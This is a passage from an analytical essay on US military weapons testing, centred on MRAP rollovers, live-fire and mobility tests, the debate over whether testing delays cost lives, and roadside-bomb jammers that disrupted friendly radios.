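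Jennifer Malone, the Pentagon's lead safety officer for MRAPs, said the designers had known from the start that the trucks would be prone to roll over if drivers didn't take precautions (Miles, *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents*, 2008). Officials went ahead because they wanted to protect troops from bombs as soon as possible.

They also had a recent warning from accidents with the Humvee. *Investigation of Rollover, Lateral Handling, and Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers of Tactical Vehicles*, published in October 2006, linked many accidents to the armour that units had added to Humvees and other trucks. Central Command combined the Marines' requests for MRAPs that month. Jennings (2010), a safety officer who served in both wars, wrote that heavy gun turrets on the roof made the problem worse by raising the Humvee's centre of gravity. Drowning was a known danger too. When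 the Army named a contributing cause for a death in a land vehicle, it was drowning in 70 per cent of cases, according to *Causes of Nonbattle Injury Fatalities Among U.S. Army Soldiers*, which covers 2001 to 2006.

The first fatal MRAP accident happened north of Baghdad on 23 April 2008. A Caiman was crossing an irrigation canal at 5 miles an hour when the driver turned too sharply and the rear tyres caught the soft edge of the road, which began to collapse. The truck rolled onto its side and slid into 10 feet of water. Two of the six soldiers inside drowned. Troops who rushed to help couldn't pry off the thick windscreen or open the armoured door. On 29 June, three Green Berets drowned when their RG-31, a smaller MRAP, rolled into a canal in southern Afghanistan. CBS News' *Normal Driving A Risk For Military Trucks*, an Associated Press story from that July, reported five rollover deaths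 so far, which means these drownings accounted for all of them.

The early accident counts conflict. Malone gave 43 rollovers by late July 2008, but *MRAP rollover training simulator saves lives* (Freeburg, 2009) cited Army statistics showing 144 by the end of March 2008. That date may be a mistake for March 2009, because 144 would then fit the later totals. *Prevention of Injury in Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicle Accidents* (Pakulski, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) gives 178 rollovers among 420 accidents between November 2007 and August 2009. Army records up to June 2009 list nine deaths in MRAP accidents, all in rollovers and five by drowning.

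The fullest count comes from Rice (2013), a briefing by a Pentagon safety official that covers almost six years. It lists 2,382 accidents, including 915 rollovers with 872 reported injuries. Twenty-one of the rollovers killed 32 Americans, 14 by drowning and 18 by blunt force. MRAP accidents of all kinds also killed 54 people of other nationalities. Rice sorted the rollovers by how they began:

| How the rollover began | Number | Share |
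|---|---|---|
| Uneven ground, or ground that collapsed | 486 | 53% |
| A swerve on flat ground | 202 | 22% |
| Hitting an object | 40 | 4% |
| Unknown | 187 | 20% |

These figures don't include miles driven, so they don't show that an MRAP was more likely to roll over than a Humvee. New America's *Understanding the Shocking Death Toll in Military Vehicle Rollovers* (2024) reports that most military rollovers involve Humvees, though the services also own many of them.

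MRAPs were also tall enough to catch on the power lines that residents of Iraqi towns had strung low across the streets, and some troops were shocked or otherwise injured. Pakulski and colleagues report 16 contacts with power lines by August 2009. The causes of death that Rice lists for American troops do not include electrocution.

The military first responded with training. Drivers already had to take a hands-on course, and after the April drownings the Army told crews to wear seat belts, practise escaping from an overturned truck and make sure everyone on board knew when water was near. By July 2009 it was sending rollover simulators to Afghanistan so crews could rehearse the escape. It issued a new standard for MRAP driver training in early 2011, almost four years after the programme's first trucks reached Iraq. In July 2011, American forces in Afghanistan set up a team to reduce rollovers.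 Rice recorded no American rollover deaths between 25 April 2012 and October 2013. Training may have helped, but the American force in Afghanistan was also shrinking.

The mechanical fix, electronic stability control, took longer. It brakes individual wheels and cuts engine power when a vehicle is about to go out of control. According to Parsons (2015), in *Army outfits first vehicles with electronic stability control*, the Army's MRAP office began work on it in 2010 and started fitting it to Navistar's MaxxPro MRAPs in late 2014. Pakulski and colleagues recommended it for every MRAP, citing research that civilian cars with the system have 70 to 90 per cent fewer fatal rollovers. MRAPs were unlikely to benefit as much. Parsons, who worked in the MRAP office, accepted that the system would not have prevented rollovers in which the road collapsed, and in Rice's figures, swerves on flat ground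 caused only 28 per cent of the rollovers with a known cause. Pakulski and colleagues also recommended small emergency air supplies for crews trapped under water, which would have helped whatever caused the rollover.

Normal testing before fielding would have added little to what engineers already knew about stability. According to the National Academies, engineers can calculate the stability factor from laboratory measurements or tilt a whole vehicle on a table. An MRAP would probably have passed such tests. *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicle Rollover*, an unofficial website's summary of a military briefing, says that test data revealed no stability fault and that MRAPs handled much like other military vehicles of their size. This is plausible because heavy trucks generally tip easily. *Rollover of Heavy Commercial Vehicles* reports that a loaded heavy truck's rollover threshold is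 often well below 0.5 g, or a sideways force of half the vehicle's weight, while a passenger car's is almost always above 1 g.

A more useful test would have put ordinary soldiers in a 19-ton truck on a narrow canal road with weak edges. An operational test before fielding could have included this, but only if the testers had thought to reproduce those roads. It would probably have led to better training rather than a different truck. The Pentagon could have provided much of that training in 2007 without a test, because it already knew that military trucks rolled over and that soldiers drowned in them.

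### Driving off the road

The programme had asked for very little off-road speed. DOD reported for fiscal 2008 that, in the operational tests of 2007 and 2008, the trucks carried units well on main and secondary roads, but their size and weight limited them across country and in towns. Soldiers in the survey that Sullivan cited likewise considered MRAPs well suited to convoys, raids and clearing bombs from roads, but not to patrols in narrow streets or long drives off-road.

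The trucks' difficulty driving off-road became a bigger problem in Afghanistan because of its mountains and unpaved roads. A truck that has to stay on the road is also easier to attack, because insurgents know where it will pass. The programme tried to solve this by fitting independent suspension, which lets each wheel move up and down on its own. With a solid axle, a rock under one wheel also tilts the opposite wheel, so the truck leans and loses grip.

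In December 2009 the Army finished tests at Yuma of two candidate trucks for Afghanistan, including Force Protection's Cougar with independent suspension. *MRAP Family of Vehicles*, the operational test office (DOT&E)'s public summary for fiscal 2010, rated the Cougar able to carry units over Afghan terrain. The office expected the new suspension to let units move less predictably, stay under armour longer and approach their objectives in more ways.

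The other was the MaxxPro Dash, a smaller and lighter version of Navistar's truck that still had the original suspension. It couldn't cross open country, and it averaged 121 miles between breakdowns serious enough to stop a mission, against a requirement of 600. The office rated it neither effective for Afghanistan nor suitable. The programme had bought 822 of these trucks in September 2008, 15 months before the test ended, to get better mobility. It then planned to fit them with independent suspension and test them again in fiscal 2011.

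The Pentagon also bought a new truck for Afghanistan, the MRAP All Terrain Vehicle (M-ATV), for an estimated $12.5 billion. The programme again tested and fielded the vehicles at the same time, but it applied lessons from the earlier purchase by testing competing trucks before choosing one and sending none to troops until it had verified their safety. GAO reported no major problems in testing or early use. By late August 2010 the government had received 7,488 M-ATVs, and 4,379 were with units in Afghanistan. *Armor* (2010), an article on the military news site StrategyPage, reports that troops found they could safely drive an M-ATV over ground that would be dangerous for an ordinary MRAP.

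Good test results didn't prevent fatal accidents. *How Did Our Army Do?* (Wolf, 2012) reports that eight soldiers died in M-ATV rollovers and a ninth in a Cougar in the fiscal year that ended in September 2011. Wolf, the general in charge of the Army's safety centre, noted that demand for these trucks in Afghanistan had grown enormously, so more driving may explain some of the deaths. Crews may also have driven the M-ATV on steeper and rougher ground because it could handle it. Without accident rates per mile, it isn't possible to tell whether the M-ATV was safer than earlier MRAPs.

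Normal testing would have found the mobility problem before fielding, because later operational tests did find it. But earlier testing probably wouldn't have changed the first big orders. The programme had accepted poor off-road performance in its requirement, and in 2007 it mainly needed trucks for the roads of Iraq.

The Dash is a much clearer case for testing first. The programme bought it to improve mobility, so mobility was the main thing to check. A short trial on rough ground in 2008 would probably have shown that making the truck smaller and lighter didn't improve mobility enough. The programme could then have asked for a better suspension to be fitted on the production line instead of planning to retrofit hundreds of trucks.

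### Protection against larger bombs

The MRAP office originally planned live fire tests only at the threshold level, the minimum required for explosions under the hull and at the side. Insurgents were already using larger bombs where the trucks would go, according to DOT&E's 2016 report.

A test at one charge size can show whether a truck passes, but not how much larger a charge it could withstand. Suppose two trucks both protect their crews against a 10-kilogram charge, but one starts to fail at 11 kilograms and the other at 20. Both would pass a 10-kilogram test, so a commander would not know from the results to send the stronger truck down the more dangerous road.

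The operational test office required larger charges, matched to bombs troops had faced in combat, and worked with the Army and Marine Corps to arrange the tests quickly. The trucks had serious weaknesses against these charges, and the models differed more sharply as the charges grew. DOD's fiscal 2008 summary had already stated publicly that the models differed in how much protection they gave above the required level, though it didn't rank them. It also stated that many kinds of attack could disable the truck itself.

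DOT&E immediately reported the new findings to the Pentagon's leaders and to commanders in the field, despite resistance from the Army. It did not give the Army's reasons. The Army may have worried that bomb-makers would learn which charges each truck could not withstand. That concern would justify classifying the results, but not withholding them from commanders who were choosing trucks for patrols.

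In March 2010, DOT&E sent a full assessment of the MRAP fleet to Congress and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates. Gates then ordered more live fire tests on two models, which DOT&E did not name in its public summary. The Army's test command ran the tests under a plan DOT&E had approved.

The findings led to changes in equipment and tactics. The programme office designed and tested modifications that mechanics could fit to trucks in the war zones and manufacturers could build into new ones. The Army and Marine Corps also considered the differences between models when deciding which to keep. DOT&E concluded that its reports had probably saved lives, but it was judging its own work and gave no casualty figures. Still, the services had good reason to act on the results, because the larger charges were based on records of real attacks.

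If the programme had completed its original live fire plan before sending any trucks to Iraq, it would have fielded them later and still not known how they performed against the larger bombs. Normal testing would have found this weakness only if an independent office had the authority to reject the plan. Every MRAP still gave more protection than a Humvee, so the finding was not a reason to keep troops in Humvees. The finding would have been most useful in early 2007, when the Marine Corps was deciding how many trucks to order from each company.

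A V-shaped hull gives little protection against explosively formed penetrators, bombs that fire a metal slug through a truck's side. In July 2007 the programme asked companies for a more heavily armoured vehicle, the MRAP II. Two companies delivered prototypes, but by the end of fiscal 2008 the Pentagon had not decided to buy any. It was also developing extra armour for the trucks it already had. The Pentagon would have learned little from normal testing about the need for extra armour, because the programme had recognised the threat within a few months of the first deliveries.

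Added armour had already made the Humvee less stable, as *The effect of up armoring* (2016) describes, and it could do the same to an MRAP. Suppose mechanics added two tons of armour, centred 6 feet above the ground, to the 19-ton Caiman in the earlier example. Its centre of gravity would rise from 4.05 to 4.24 feet, and its stability factor would fall from 0.86 to 0.83. On a soft road edge, the extra weight might matter more than this small loss of stability, since uneven or collapsing ground started most of the rollovers with a known cause. The Army's evaluators had also listed payload restrictions among the trucks' limitations, so more armour left less capacity for people and equipment. In its fiscal 2008 summary, the test office recommended adequate testing for every such upgrade and asked the Army to assess all the models using data from the units already driving them.

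## The argument that slow testing costs lives

Rollovers in MRAPs killed 32 Americans in almost six years. People who favour early fielding accept that faults like this kill, but they point out that waiting kills too, and that in a war a late truck can be more dangerous than an imperfect one. While testers drive a new truck around a proving ground, soldiers patrol in the old one, and some die who would have lived in the new one. Nobody counts these deaths the way investigators count deaths from a faulty truck, because the report on a soldier killed in a Humvee lists a bomb as the cause and leaves out the test schedule. An official who fears blame therefore has a reason to test for too long.

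### The cost of delay as a formula

On this argument, fielding now is better than testing first when

(*a* − *b*) × *N* × *T* > *D*

Here *a* is the share of exposed troops who become casualties each month without the new system, and *b* is what that share would be if they had the system and it worked as designed. *N* is the number of people who would have the system during the extra wait that testing adds, and *T* is the length of that wait in months. *D* is the expected number of casualties from faults that the tests would have caught. An estimate of *D* is the chance of such a fault, multiplied by the casualties it would cause each month and by the number of months until someone repairs it.

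*T* can be much shorter than the test. If a factory needs six months to build the trucks, a four-month test during that time adds no delay. *N* depends on how many trucks exist. Manufacturers had built only 200 MRAPs by the end of June 2007, so holding those back for a month would have affected roughly 2,000 people at most. Stopping the production lines for a month would have done more harm, because every later truck would also have arrived a month late.

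Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 soldiers die each month patrolling in old trucks, and new trucks would cut that to 4. Testing would delay the new trucks by six months. They have a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault that the tests would find, and the fault would kill 3 soldiers a month for eight months until mechanics fixed it. Waiting for the tests would lead to 6 × 6 = 36 more deaths, while skipping them would lead to an expected 0.3 × 3 × 8 = 7.2 deaths from the fault, so on these numbers the army should send the trucks now.

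The answer changes if the new truck is only slightly better than the old one, or if mechanics can't repair the fault and the trucks stay in use for five years:

| Invented case | Deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from the fault | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large benefit, fault repaired in 8 months | 36 | 7.2 | Field now |
| New truck cuts monthly deaths only from 10 to 9 | 6 | 7.2 | Test first |
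| Large benefit, fault never repaired in 60 months | 36 | 54 | Test first |

In the last case, even a faulty truck is safer than the old one, since it saves 6 soldiers a month and kills 3. Waiting six months for a sound truck would still save more lives, if the manufacturer can correct the design in that time.

The army could also test the trucks while sending them, as the MRAP programme did, so nobody would have to wait. If the tests found the fault early and cut the repair time from eight months to five, expected deaths from it would fall from 7.2 to 4.5.

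The main difficulty with the formula is that officials need *b* before they can use it, and *b* is one of the things an operational test is supposed to measure. Officials who skip the test have to get *b* from other evidence, which did exist for the MRAP. Gayl (2013) cites a 2007 news report in which a Marine general said that 300 attacks on the mine-resistant vehicles already in Iraq had caused no deaths. If those attacks were typical, the chance of a death in such an attack was probably below 1 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for helmets. Few new weapons have a record like that before the main purchase.

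### The request that stopped in 2005

The best-known evidence of harm caused by delay is a request that the Marine Corps failed to answer. On 17 February 2005 the deputy commander of I Marine Expeditionary Force, whose troops were fighting in Iraq, asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. He sent the request through the Marine Corps' procedure for urgent needs to its Combat Development Command, which works out what equipment the service requires. In June the Commandant, the head of the Marine Corps, decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with the M1114, a Humvee with factory-fitted armour. Its production line was already running, and Marine officials considered it the fastest way to get better protection.

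In August the Combat Development Command stopped working on the request, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008). The command had not drawn up a course of action, tried to find money or taken the request to the senior council that could have approved a purchase. It also failed to suggest the joint process for urgent needs, which the Joint Staff had set up in July. Commanders in Iraq had to ask again in May and July 2006, and those requests led to the MRAP programme. The first contract came 21 months after the original request.

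The Inspector General found no criminal negligence, but concluded that the M1114 did not adequately protect Marines from bombs exploding underneath it, and that such attacks were increasing. The auditors also blamed the wider department, which had known before 2003 that mines were the main threat to trucks in this kind of war and that flat-bottomed Humvees were vulnerable to them. It had also known that trucks with V-shaped hulls were available and could cut mine injuries by as much as 70 per cent and almost eliminate deaths.

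The audit followed a January 2008 study in which Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser at Marine Corps headquarters, alleged that Marines had died because officials failed to act on the request. The Associated Press published a leaked copy in February, and the Marine Corps asked for an independent review, DVIDS reported. Gayl sought whistleblower protection after senior officials retaliated against him, according to Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012). His study also described a market survey by the Marine Corps' buying office in response to the 2005 request. The survey listed ten commercial vehicles, including the Cougar and the RG-31, that met the request's basic standard of protection better than the M1114 did.

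Testing caused none of this delay. The Marine Corps never got as far as choosing a vehicle to test, because officials believed that the armoured Humvee had already solved the problem. The request was an extreme case, but the procedure was generally slow. Auditors who examined 29 urgent Marine requests found that the service took about six months on average just to identify and validate a solution, according to *Government Audit*, an article by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Removing every legal testing requirement would not have shortened that time.

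### Official estimates of lives saved

Robert Gates, who made the MRAP the Pentagon's top priority in 2007, gave little weight to the risk of buying too many. Diplomatic Courier quotes him as saying, "I don't care what we have left over at the end." In 2011 he said the trucks had saved "thousands and thousands of lives". A year later he told USA Today, for its article *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*, that nobody could determine the number, but he had no doubt it was in the thousands. He based this on what troops in both wars had told him. Such accounts are good evidence that the trucks withstood large bombs, but survivors can't know what would have happened to them in a Humvee.

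In 2011 the Pentagon estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives. In 2012 an unnamed senior official told USA Today that this was too high, and the new figure was more than 2,000 American lives in Afghanistan. The first estimate was never plausible, because the Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month in Iraq over 71 months, or about 2,400 in all, and 40,000 is more than 16 times that. The Pentagon may have counted everyone who survived an attack in an MRAP, including the many who would also have survived in a Humvee.

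Comparisons of what happens in an attack are more useful. The Inspector General wrote that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in an MRAP than in an armoured Humvee. Diplomatic Courier gives casualty rates of 6 per cent for MRAPs, 15 per cent for the M1 tank and 22 per cent for armoured Humvees, apparently among troops whose vehicle was attacked. The Humvee rate is a little under four times the MRAP rate. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, claimed that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion. This can't be literally true if 78 per cent of the people in an attacked Humvee were unhurt. He may have meant that they were 14 times less likely to die.

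However, the formula uses casualties per month, and these figures are casualties per attack. Converting them means multiplying by the number of attacks each month, and two economists argued that this number changed when troops got a different vehicle.

### What Rohlfs and Sullivan found

Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, examined whether Army battalions lost fewer soldiers after they received better-protected trucks. (Ryan Sullivan is an economist at the Naval Postgraduate School, not the GAO director who testified on MRAPs.) They used restricted Pentagon data on about a fifth of the Army's battalions in the war, and had to withhold the names of the vehicles and the country in order to publish. According to Breaking Defense, the country was Iraq and the data ran from May 2004 to March 2010. They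 compared light trucks costing about $50,000, medium ones costing $170,000, and heavy ones costing $600,000. In a later *Foreign Affairs* article, they identified the medium truck as the factory-armoured Humvee and the heavy one as the MRAP.

Their basic equation for a battalion's deaths in a month was

deaths = *c*₁ × light trucks + *c*₂ × medium trucks + *c*₃ × MRAPs + other factors

The difference *c*₃ − *c*₂ is the change in monthly deaths when a battalion swaps one medium truck for one MRAP. The Army may have sent the best trucks to the most dangerous places, so a simple comparison between battalions could mislead. In their preferred versions, Rohlfs and Sullivan therefore compared each battalion with itself before and after its trucks changed. In most of those versions, they also compared it with other battalions in the same province in the same month, to account for general changes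 in the fighting.

They then asked whether the lives saved justified the money, valuing each prevented death at $7.5 million, a common American figure. They estimated that a medium truck cost $345,000 over three years and an MRAP $780,000, including fuel, maintenance and transport. Replacing 100 medium trucks with MRAPs therefore cost about an extra $1.2 million a month, and had to prevent at least 0.161 deaths a month to be worthwhile.

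| Swap of 100 trucks in infantry battalions | Estimated change in deaths per month | Reduction needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light to medium | 0.04 to 0.43 fewer | 0.075 |
| Medium to MRAP | 0.05 fewer to 0.15 more | 0.161 |

The medium truck was probably a good purchase for infantry battalions. Two of the three preferred estimates put its cost below $2 million per life saved and the third put it at $9.1 million, although most of the underlying estimates of deaths prevented were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The MRAP saved few or no more lives than the medium truck in any kind of battalion. In armoured and cavalry battalions, deaths tended to rise with the number of MRAPs. Rohlfs and Sullivan attribute this to these units starting to use trucks for work they had previously done in tanks and other heavy vehicles.

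If Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, the Marine Corps' decision in 2005 looks better than it does in the Inspector General's report. The Corps chose the armoured Humvee, which was already in production and which, on these estimates, saved lives at low cost. But Rohlfs and Sullivan had no data on Marines, and they measured the MRAP in a quiet part of the war, when there were few deaths for it to prevent. Army casualties in Iraq peaked in June 2007, and the Army's records show no MRAPs there until after October. The average medium truck belonged to a battalion that had a death or combat injury on 0.44 days a month, compared with 0.10 for the average MRAP.

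The economists made a rough correction for this problem. They assumed that the MRAP's effect would grow in proportion to the number of days with casualties, and multiplied it by four to match a typical month of the war. The cost per life saved then fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, which would make the MRAP an excellent purchase. They called this "very suggestive evidence", but it depends heavily on the assumption. This estimate matters more to the argument about delay than their main result, because the Marines who asked for MRAPs in 2005 did so before the worst of the fighting.

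Their estimates can also fill in the left side of the formula. In the three preferred versions, a six-month delay in replacing 1,000 light trucks with medium ones would have led to between 5 and 26 additional deaths in infantry battalions. A six-month delay in replacing 1,000 medium trucks with MRAPs would have led to almost no additional deaths in 2008 or 2009. With the correction for a typical month, it would have led to roughly 18 to 52. The right decision about whether to delay the same truck for the same test could therefore change from one year of the war to another.

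### The replies

The Pentagon rejected the findings and said that classified data proved the value of the vehicles used in Afghanistan, which doesn't answer a study of Iraq. Gayl objected that Rohlfs and Sullivan had not looked at how each soldier died or whether an MRAP would have protected him, and that they had overlooked benefits beyond protecting the vehicle's occupants. He told Breaking Defense that MRAPs had forced insurgents to change their tactics, so that they attacked less often, used up their bombs faster and exposed themselves more while preparing an ambush.

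Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, accepted that a soldier is safer in an MRAP when a bomb goes off. But they argued that a count of deaths per attack leaves out how people respond to the vehicles. Insurgents may attack soldiers on foot instead, and soldiers who feel safer may take more risks. A comparison of all deaths in a battalion includes these effects. They also pointed out that Army casualties had begun to fall sharply before many MRAPs arrived, so the vehicles could not have caused the whole decline.

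They were right that total deaths are the better measure, and the formula requires it. But their method would miss the largest benefit Gayl claimed, a reduction in the number of bomb attacks. If MRAPs led insurgents to plant fewer bombs across a whole province, battalions that still drove Humvees would have benefited too. A comparison between battalions in that province would then count the improvement as a change in the war, not as an effect of the MRAP. Rohlfs and Sullivan had acknowledged in 2011 that their estimates left out any reduction in attacks. Gayl did not estimate how large that reduction was.

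The economists conceded that Army records had missed a limited number of MRAPs that arrived early, and that the results applied only to Army units in one country during those years. They also wrote that choosing vehicles during a war is very different from judging the choice afterwards, and that they did not mean to criticise the people who made it. The evidence as a whole supports a large benefit per attack and a small benefit for the Army in Iraq after 2007. Nobody has a reliable figure for the lives that MRAPs would have saved in 2005 and 2006.

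### Whether testing causes the delays

The argument also assumes that testing is what delays equipment for the troops. Pentagon buyers had complained for years that it did, so Michael Gilmore, then head of the operational test office (DOT&E), reviewed 67 major programmes that had suffered long delays or had broken the legal limits on cost growth. DOT&E's *FY 2011 Annual Report* (2011) gives the results. In 56 programmes (84 per cent), the system had performed badly in tests. Difficulties in running a test, such as a lack of space on a range, had delayed only 8. Many programmes had more than one cause of delay, including problems with manufacturing, software and funding.

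Gilmore found only one programme, a battlefield command network, that was late solely because of the test itself. The Army postponed the network's operational test for a year because it had sent the test unit overseas, but the satellite version still reached troops on time. Operational testing was also cheap, averaging about 0.65 per cent of acquisition cost across 78 programmes.

Gilmore had an interest in this conclusion because he was defending his own office. But the Pentagon's chief buyer had commissioned a separate study, which also found that testing did not cause major delays. The two officials signed a joint memorandum saying so. Buyers would normally be quick to blame testers for delays, so their agreement is strong evidence.

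Gilmore measured delays against each programme's published schedule, which limits the review more than his interest in the result does. A programme that finished on time after two years of scheduled tests would not have counted as delayed, even though troops would have had to wait for those tests. His findings therefore refute the claim that testing makes programmes late, but they do not show how much sooner equipment would arrive if the Pentagon planned fewer tests. Supporters of early fielding could also say that a programme that stopped to fix a fault could have shipped the equipment and fixed the fault later.

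Whether that would be wise depends on *D*, and Gilmore's figures suggest that faults are common. Between 2006 and 2011 his office reported to Congress on 52 systems that had reached operational testing. Only 26 met their reliability requirement, and the office rated 16 unsuitable for use in the field. An official who skips an operational test therefore can't assume that it would have found nothing. Some faults may be only a nuisance, as with an unreliable radio, but an unreliable truck can strand its crew under fire.

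Testers can make *T* very small without giving up the test. Gilmore described how the services' test agencies combined the test of an urgently needed system with the training of the first unit to receive it. The soldiers had to learn to use the equipment anyway, so the testers could watch them without adding much to the wait.

### The argument as policy in 2025

In a speech at the National War College on 7 November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned the argument into a general rule for buying weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said twice, according to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*. He said that an 85 per cent solution in the hands of troops today was far better than an unachievable perfect one "endlessly undergoing testing", and he promised to remove "excessive testing oversight". Defense News' *Hegseth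 to slash red tape, empower program heads in acquisition revamp* (2025) reported that he also cited Gates's push for MRAPs while describing how bad the Pentagon's bureaucracy had become.

The MRAP case supports part of this argument. Hegseth complained that the old requirements process often took more than 300 days to approve one document. The Marines' 2005 request also stalled in a requirements office, and the Pentagon can speed up such work without dropping any test.

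"Acquisition risk," though, includes both the risk of wasting money on equipment that doesn't work and the risk of sending that equipment to troops. The Marine Corps ordered MRAPs before testing them, and when two companies' trucks failed, taxpayers bore the loss. If the Pentagon had sent those trucks to Iraq untested, the soldiers inside would have been at risk. Reducing the testing done before equipment reaches troops increases the operational risk that Hegseth said he wanted to reduce.

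Officials usually have to choose between two imperfect weapons, only one of which has been tested, so the comparison with a perfect weapon also oversimplifies their decision. Without a test, they may not know whether they are buying an 85 per cent solution or a 40 per cent one.

The case for speed under the formula is also much weaker in peacetime, and Hegseth's rule was meant for weapons in general, including those for wars that have not started. In the invented example, waiting six months led to 36 deaths because soldiers were already being attacked. If there is only a 5 per cent chance that the war will be under way during those months, the expected deaths from waiting fall to 1.8. A fault that also kills in training, such as a tendency to roll over, would still cause 7.2 expected deaths. Hegseth argued that the country had to arm quickly to prevent a war, and the formula does not include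 that benefit. This is a serious argument, but the weapons can deter an enemy only if they work or the enemy believes that they do.

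## Roadside-bomb jammers that blocked friendly radios

From about 2003 the American services sent 14 types of jammer to Iraq and Afghanistan, and these sometimes cut off the radios of the troops they were protecting. A jammer is a radio transmitter that stops an insurgent from setting off a bomb by remote control. The Pentagon calls these devices CREW, short for counter radio-controlled IED electronic warfare. An IED, or improvised explosive device, is a homemade bomb. Jammers were harder to judge one at a time than MRAPs, for which testers could learn most of what mattered from driving and blast tests on single trucks.

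### How a jammer blocks a bomb and a radio

A radio-controlled bomb contains a receiver, perhaps from a cordless phone or a garage door opener, that detonates it on receiving a signal. A jammer on a passing truck drowns out that signal by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Atkinson (2007), in *If you don't go after the network, you're never going to stop*, describes two kinds. Active jammers transmit constantly on preset frequencies. Reactive jammers scan for trigger signals and transmit only when they detect one they are programmed to block.

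A soldier's radio can fail for the same reason as the bomb's receiver. Suppose a soldier is listening to a 5-watt radio 1 kilometre away, and a truck with a 50-watt jammer stops 10 metres from him. In free space, with similar antennas, the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. The jammer's signal is therefore stronger than the radio's by a factor of

(50 / 5) × (1,000 / 10)² = 10 × 10,000 = 100,000

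At the soldier's radio, the jammer's signal is 100,000 times stronger than the voice, a difference of 50 decibels. The jammer can ruin reception even if it is set to a different frequency, because no transmitter keeps all its power inside the intended band. If one part in 100,000 spills into the soldier's channel, the noise there is as strong as the voice. If his radio needs the voice to be ten times stronger than the noise, the spill has to stay below one part in a million. With the truck 100 metres away, the jammer's full signal is still 1,000 times stronger than the voice. The problem is often worse near the ground, where signals fade faster than in free space, because the voice comes from farther away and so weakens more than the jamming.

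Filtering the jammer's output may not be enough to protect friendly radios. GAO explains that some receivers can't reject strong signals in neighbouring bands, so a nearby jammer can overwhelm them even if it emits nothing in their channel.

Friendly radios can also interfere with jammers. A reactive jammer has to detect a faint trigger signal, which a friendly radio on the same truck can drown out. An active jammer on the next truck could do the same, which is probably one reason jammers interfered with each other.

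### Fourteen types in about four years

Radio-controlled bombs first appeared in Afghanistan in 2002, when American forces reported fewer than two dozen homemade bombs of any kind. By late that year the Navy had developed a jammer called Acorn, which covered a set of frequencies, but bombers soon learned to use others, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*. The Army adapted equipment that protected troops from artillery and mortar fire into a jammer called Warlock Green. *More on Warlock's Tricks* (2004) describes a second model, Warlock Red, which covered different frequencies and could plug into a vehicle's cigarette lighter.

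In August 2004 General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, said he would accept any device against roadside bombs with a better than even chance of success. "I've got the greatest testing ground in the world in Iraq," he told the general who led the Pentagon's task force on the bombs, according to Small Wars Journal's *Weapon of Choice* (2007). His rule suits a jammer less well than a device that does nothing when it fails, because a jammer can block the bomb's receiver and still leave its own crew unable to call for help.

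In December 2004 the Army added $42 million to its $4.7 million Warlock budget, and in March 2005 it announced it was buying more than 8,000 jammers, according to *Army Snaps Up Jammers* (2005).

The Pentagon already had a procedure that should have led officials to consider interference. In 2003 GAO recommended that programme managers apply for spectrum certification, the official approval to use particular frequencies, and consider radio risks as early as possible. The Pentagon revised its directive accordingly in June 2004. Stu Timerman, the Army's spectrum management director, later defended the haste in Urgent Communications' *Army's jamming strategy blows up*, saying that soldiers "were getting killed left and right" and the Army had to get something into the field. The jammers were secret, and public accounts don't show whether the services skipped compatibility tests or fielded the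 jammers despite poor results.

They clearly knew too little about the place where the jammers would operate. An Army logistician told Atkinson that nobody had mapped the normal radio noise of a city full of taxis, doorbells and garage door openers. The invasion and subsequent looting had destroyed most telephone lines, so Iraqis relied on unregulated mobile phones, walkie-talkies and powerful cordless phones. The Pentagon later spent millions of dollars trying to reproduce Baghdad's airwaves in laboratories and at Yuma Proving Ground.

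The Army's next jammer performed badly despite extra testing. The Army signed the contract for Duke, a reactive jammer meant to replace the earlier models, in June 2005. It held back the first units for adjustments and more tests, then deployed them in February 2006. Duke did so poorly in Iraq that by late spring officials considered scrapping it. Meanwhile, the Marine Corps was losing many people to powerful radio-controlled bombs in western Iraq, so it had bought an active jammer called Chameleon after encouraging tests. It ordered 1,000 in November 2005 and raised the total to 4,000 in February and eventually to 10,000. Each service had a good reason for its choice, but thousands of active and reactive jammers were now arriving in Iraq together.

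Some politicians thought there was too much testing. In 2006 Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, learned that a backpack jammer he favoured still had 163 test runs to go. He accused Montgomery Meigs, the retired general who led the Pentagon's campaign against roadside bombs, of keeping the jammer from the troops. Meigs replied that it was not ready and that problems with Duke had disrupted the test schedule.

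### Losing the radio or losing the jammer

In January 2007 Naval Sea Systems Command, which managed the joint jammer programme, warned companies that a jammer could cause the "loss of all communications" from radios nearby. It also warned that friendly radios could make the jammers ineffective. It asked the companies for a device weighing no more than five pounds that would let jammers and radios work in the same vehicle. Route Fifty's *Counter-IED systems jam tactical comms in Iraq* (2007) lists the equipment the command wanted to protect: three classes of voice radio, satellite radios, GPS receivers and two systems for tracking vehicles. A month before the warning, the command had ordered 3,800 more jammers, for soldiers to wear, for $79.5 million.

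Jammers sometimes completely disrupted Blue Force Tracking, a system that shows commanders where friendly units are. They also blocked the control links to drones over Baghdad, and some crashed. Government Executive's *Mixed Signals* (2007) reports that jammers cancelled each other out and left troops unprotected. Paige Atkins, who directed the Pentagon's new spectrum organisation, said that some commanders had to choose between calling for air support by radio, operating radar and using a jammer. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that jammers also prevented Iraqi Red Crescent ambulance crews from using their radios.

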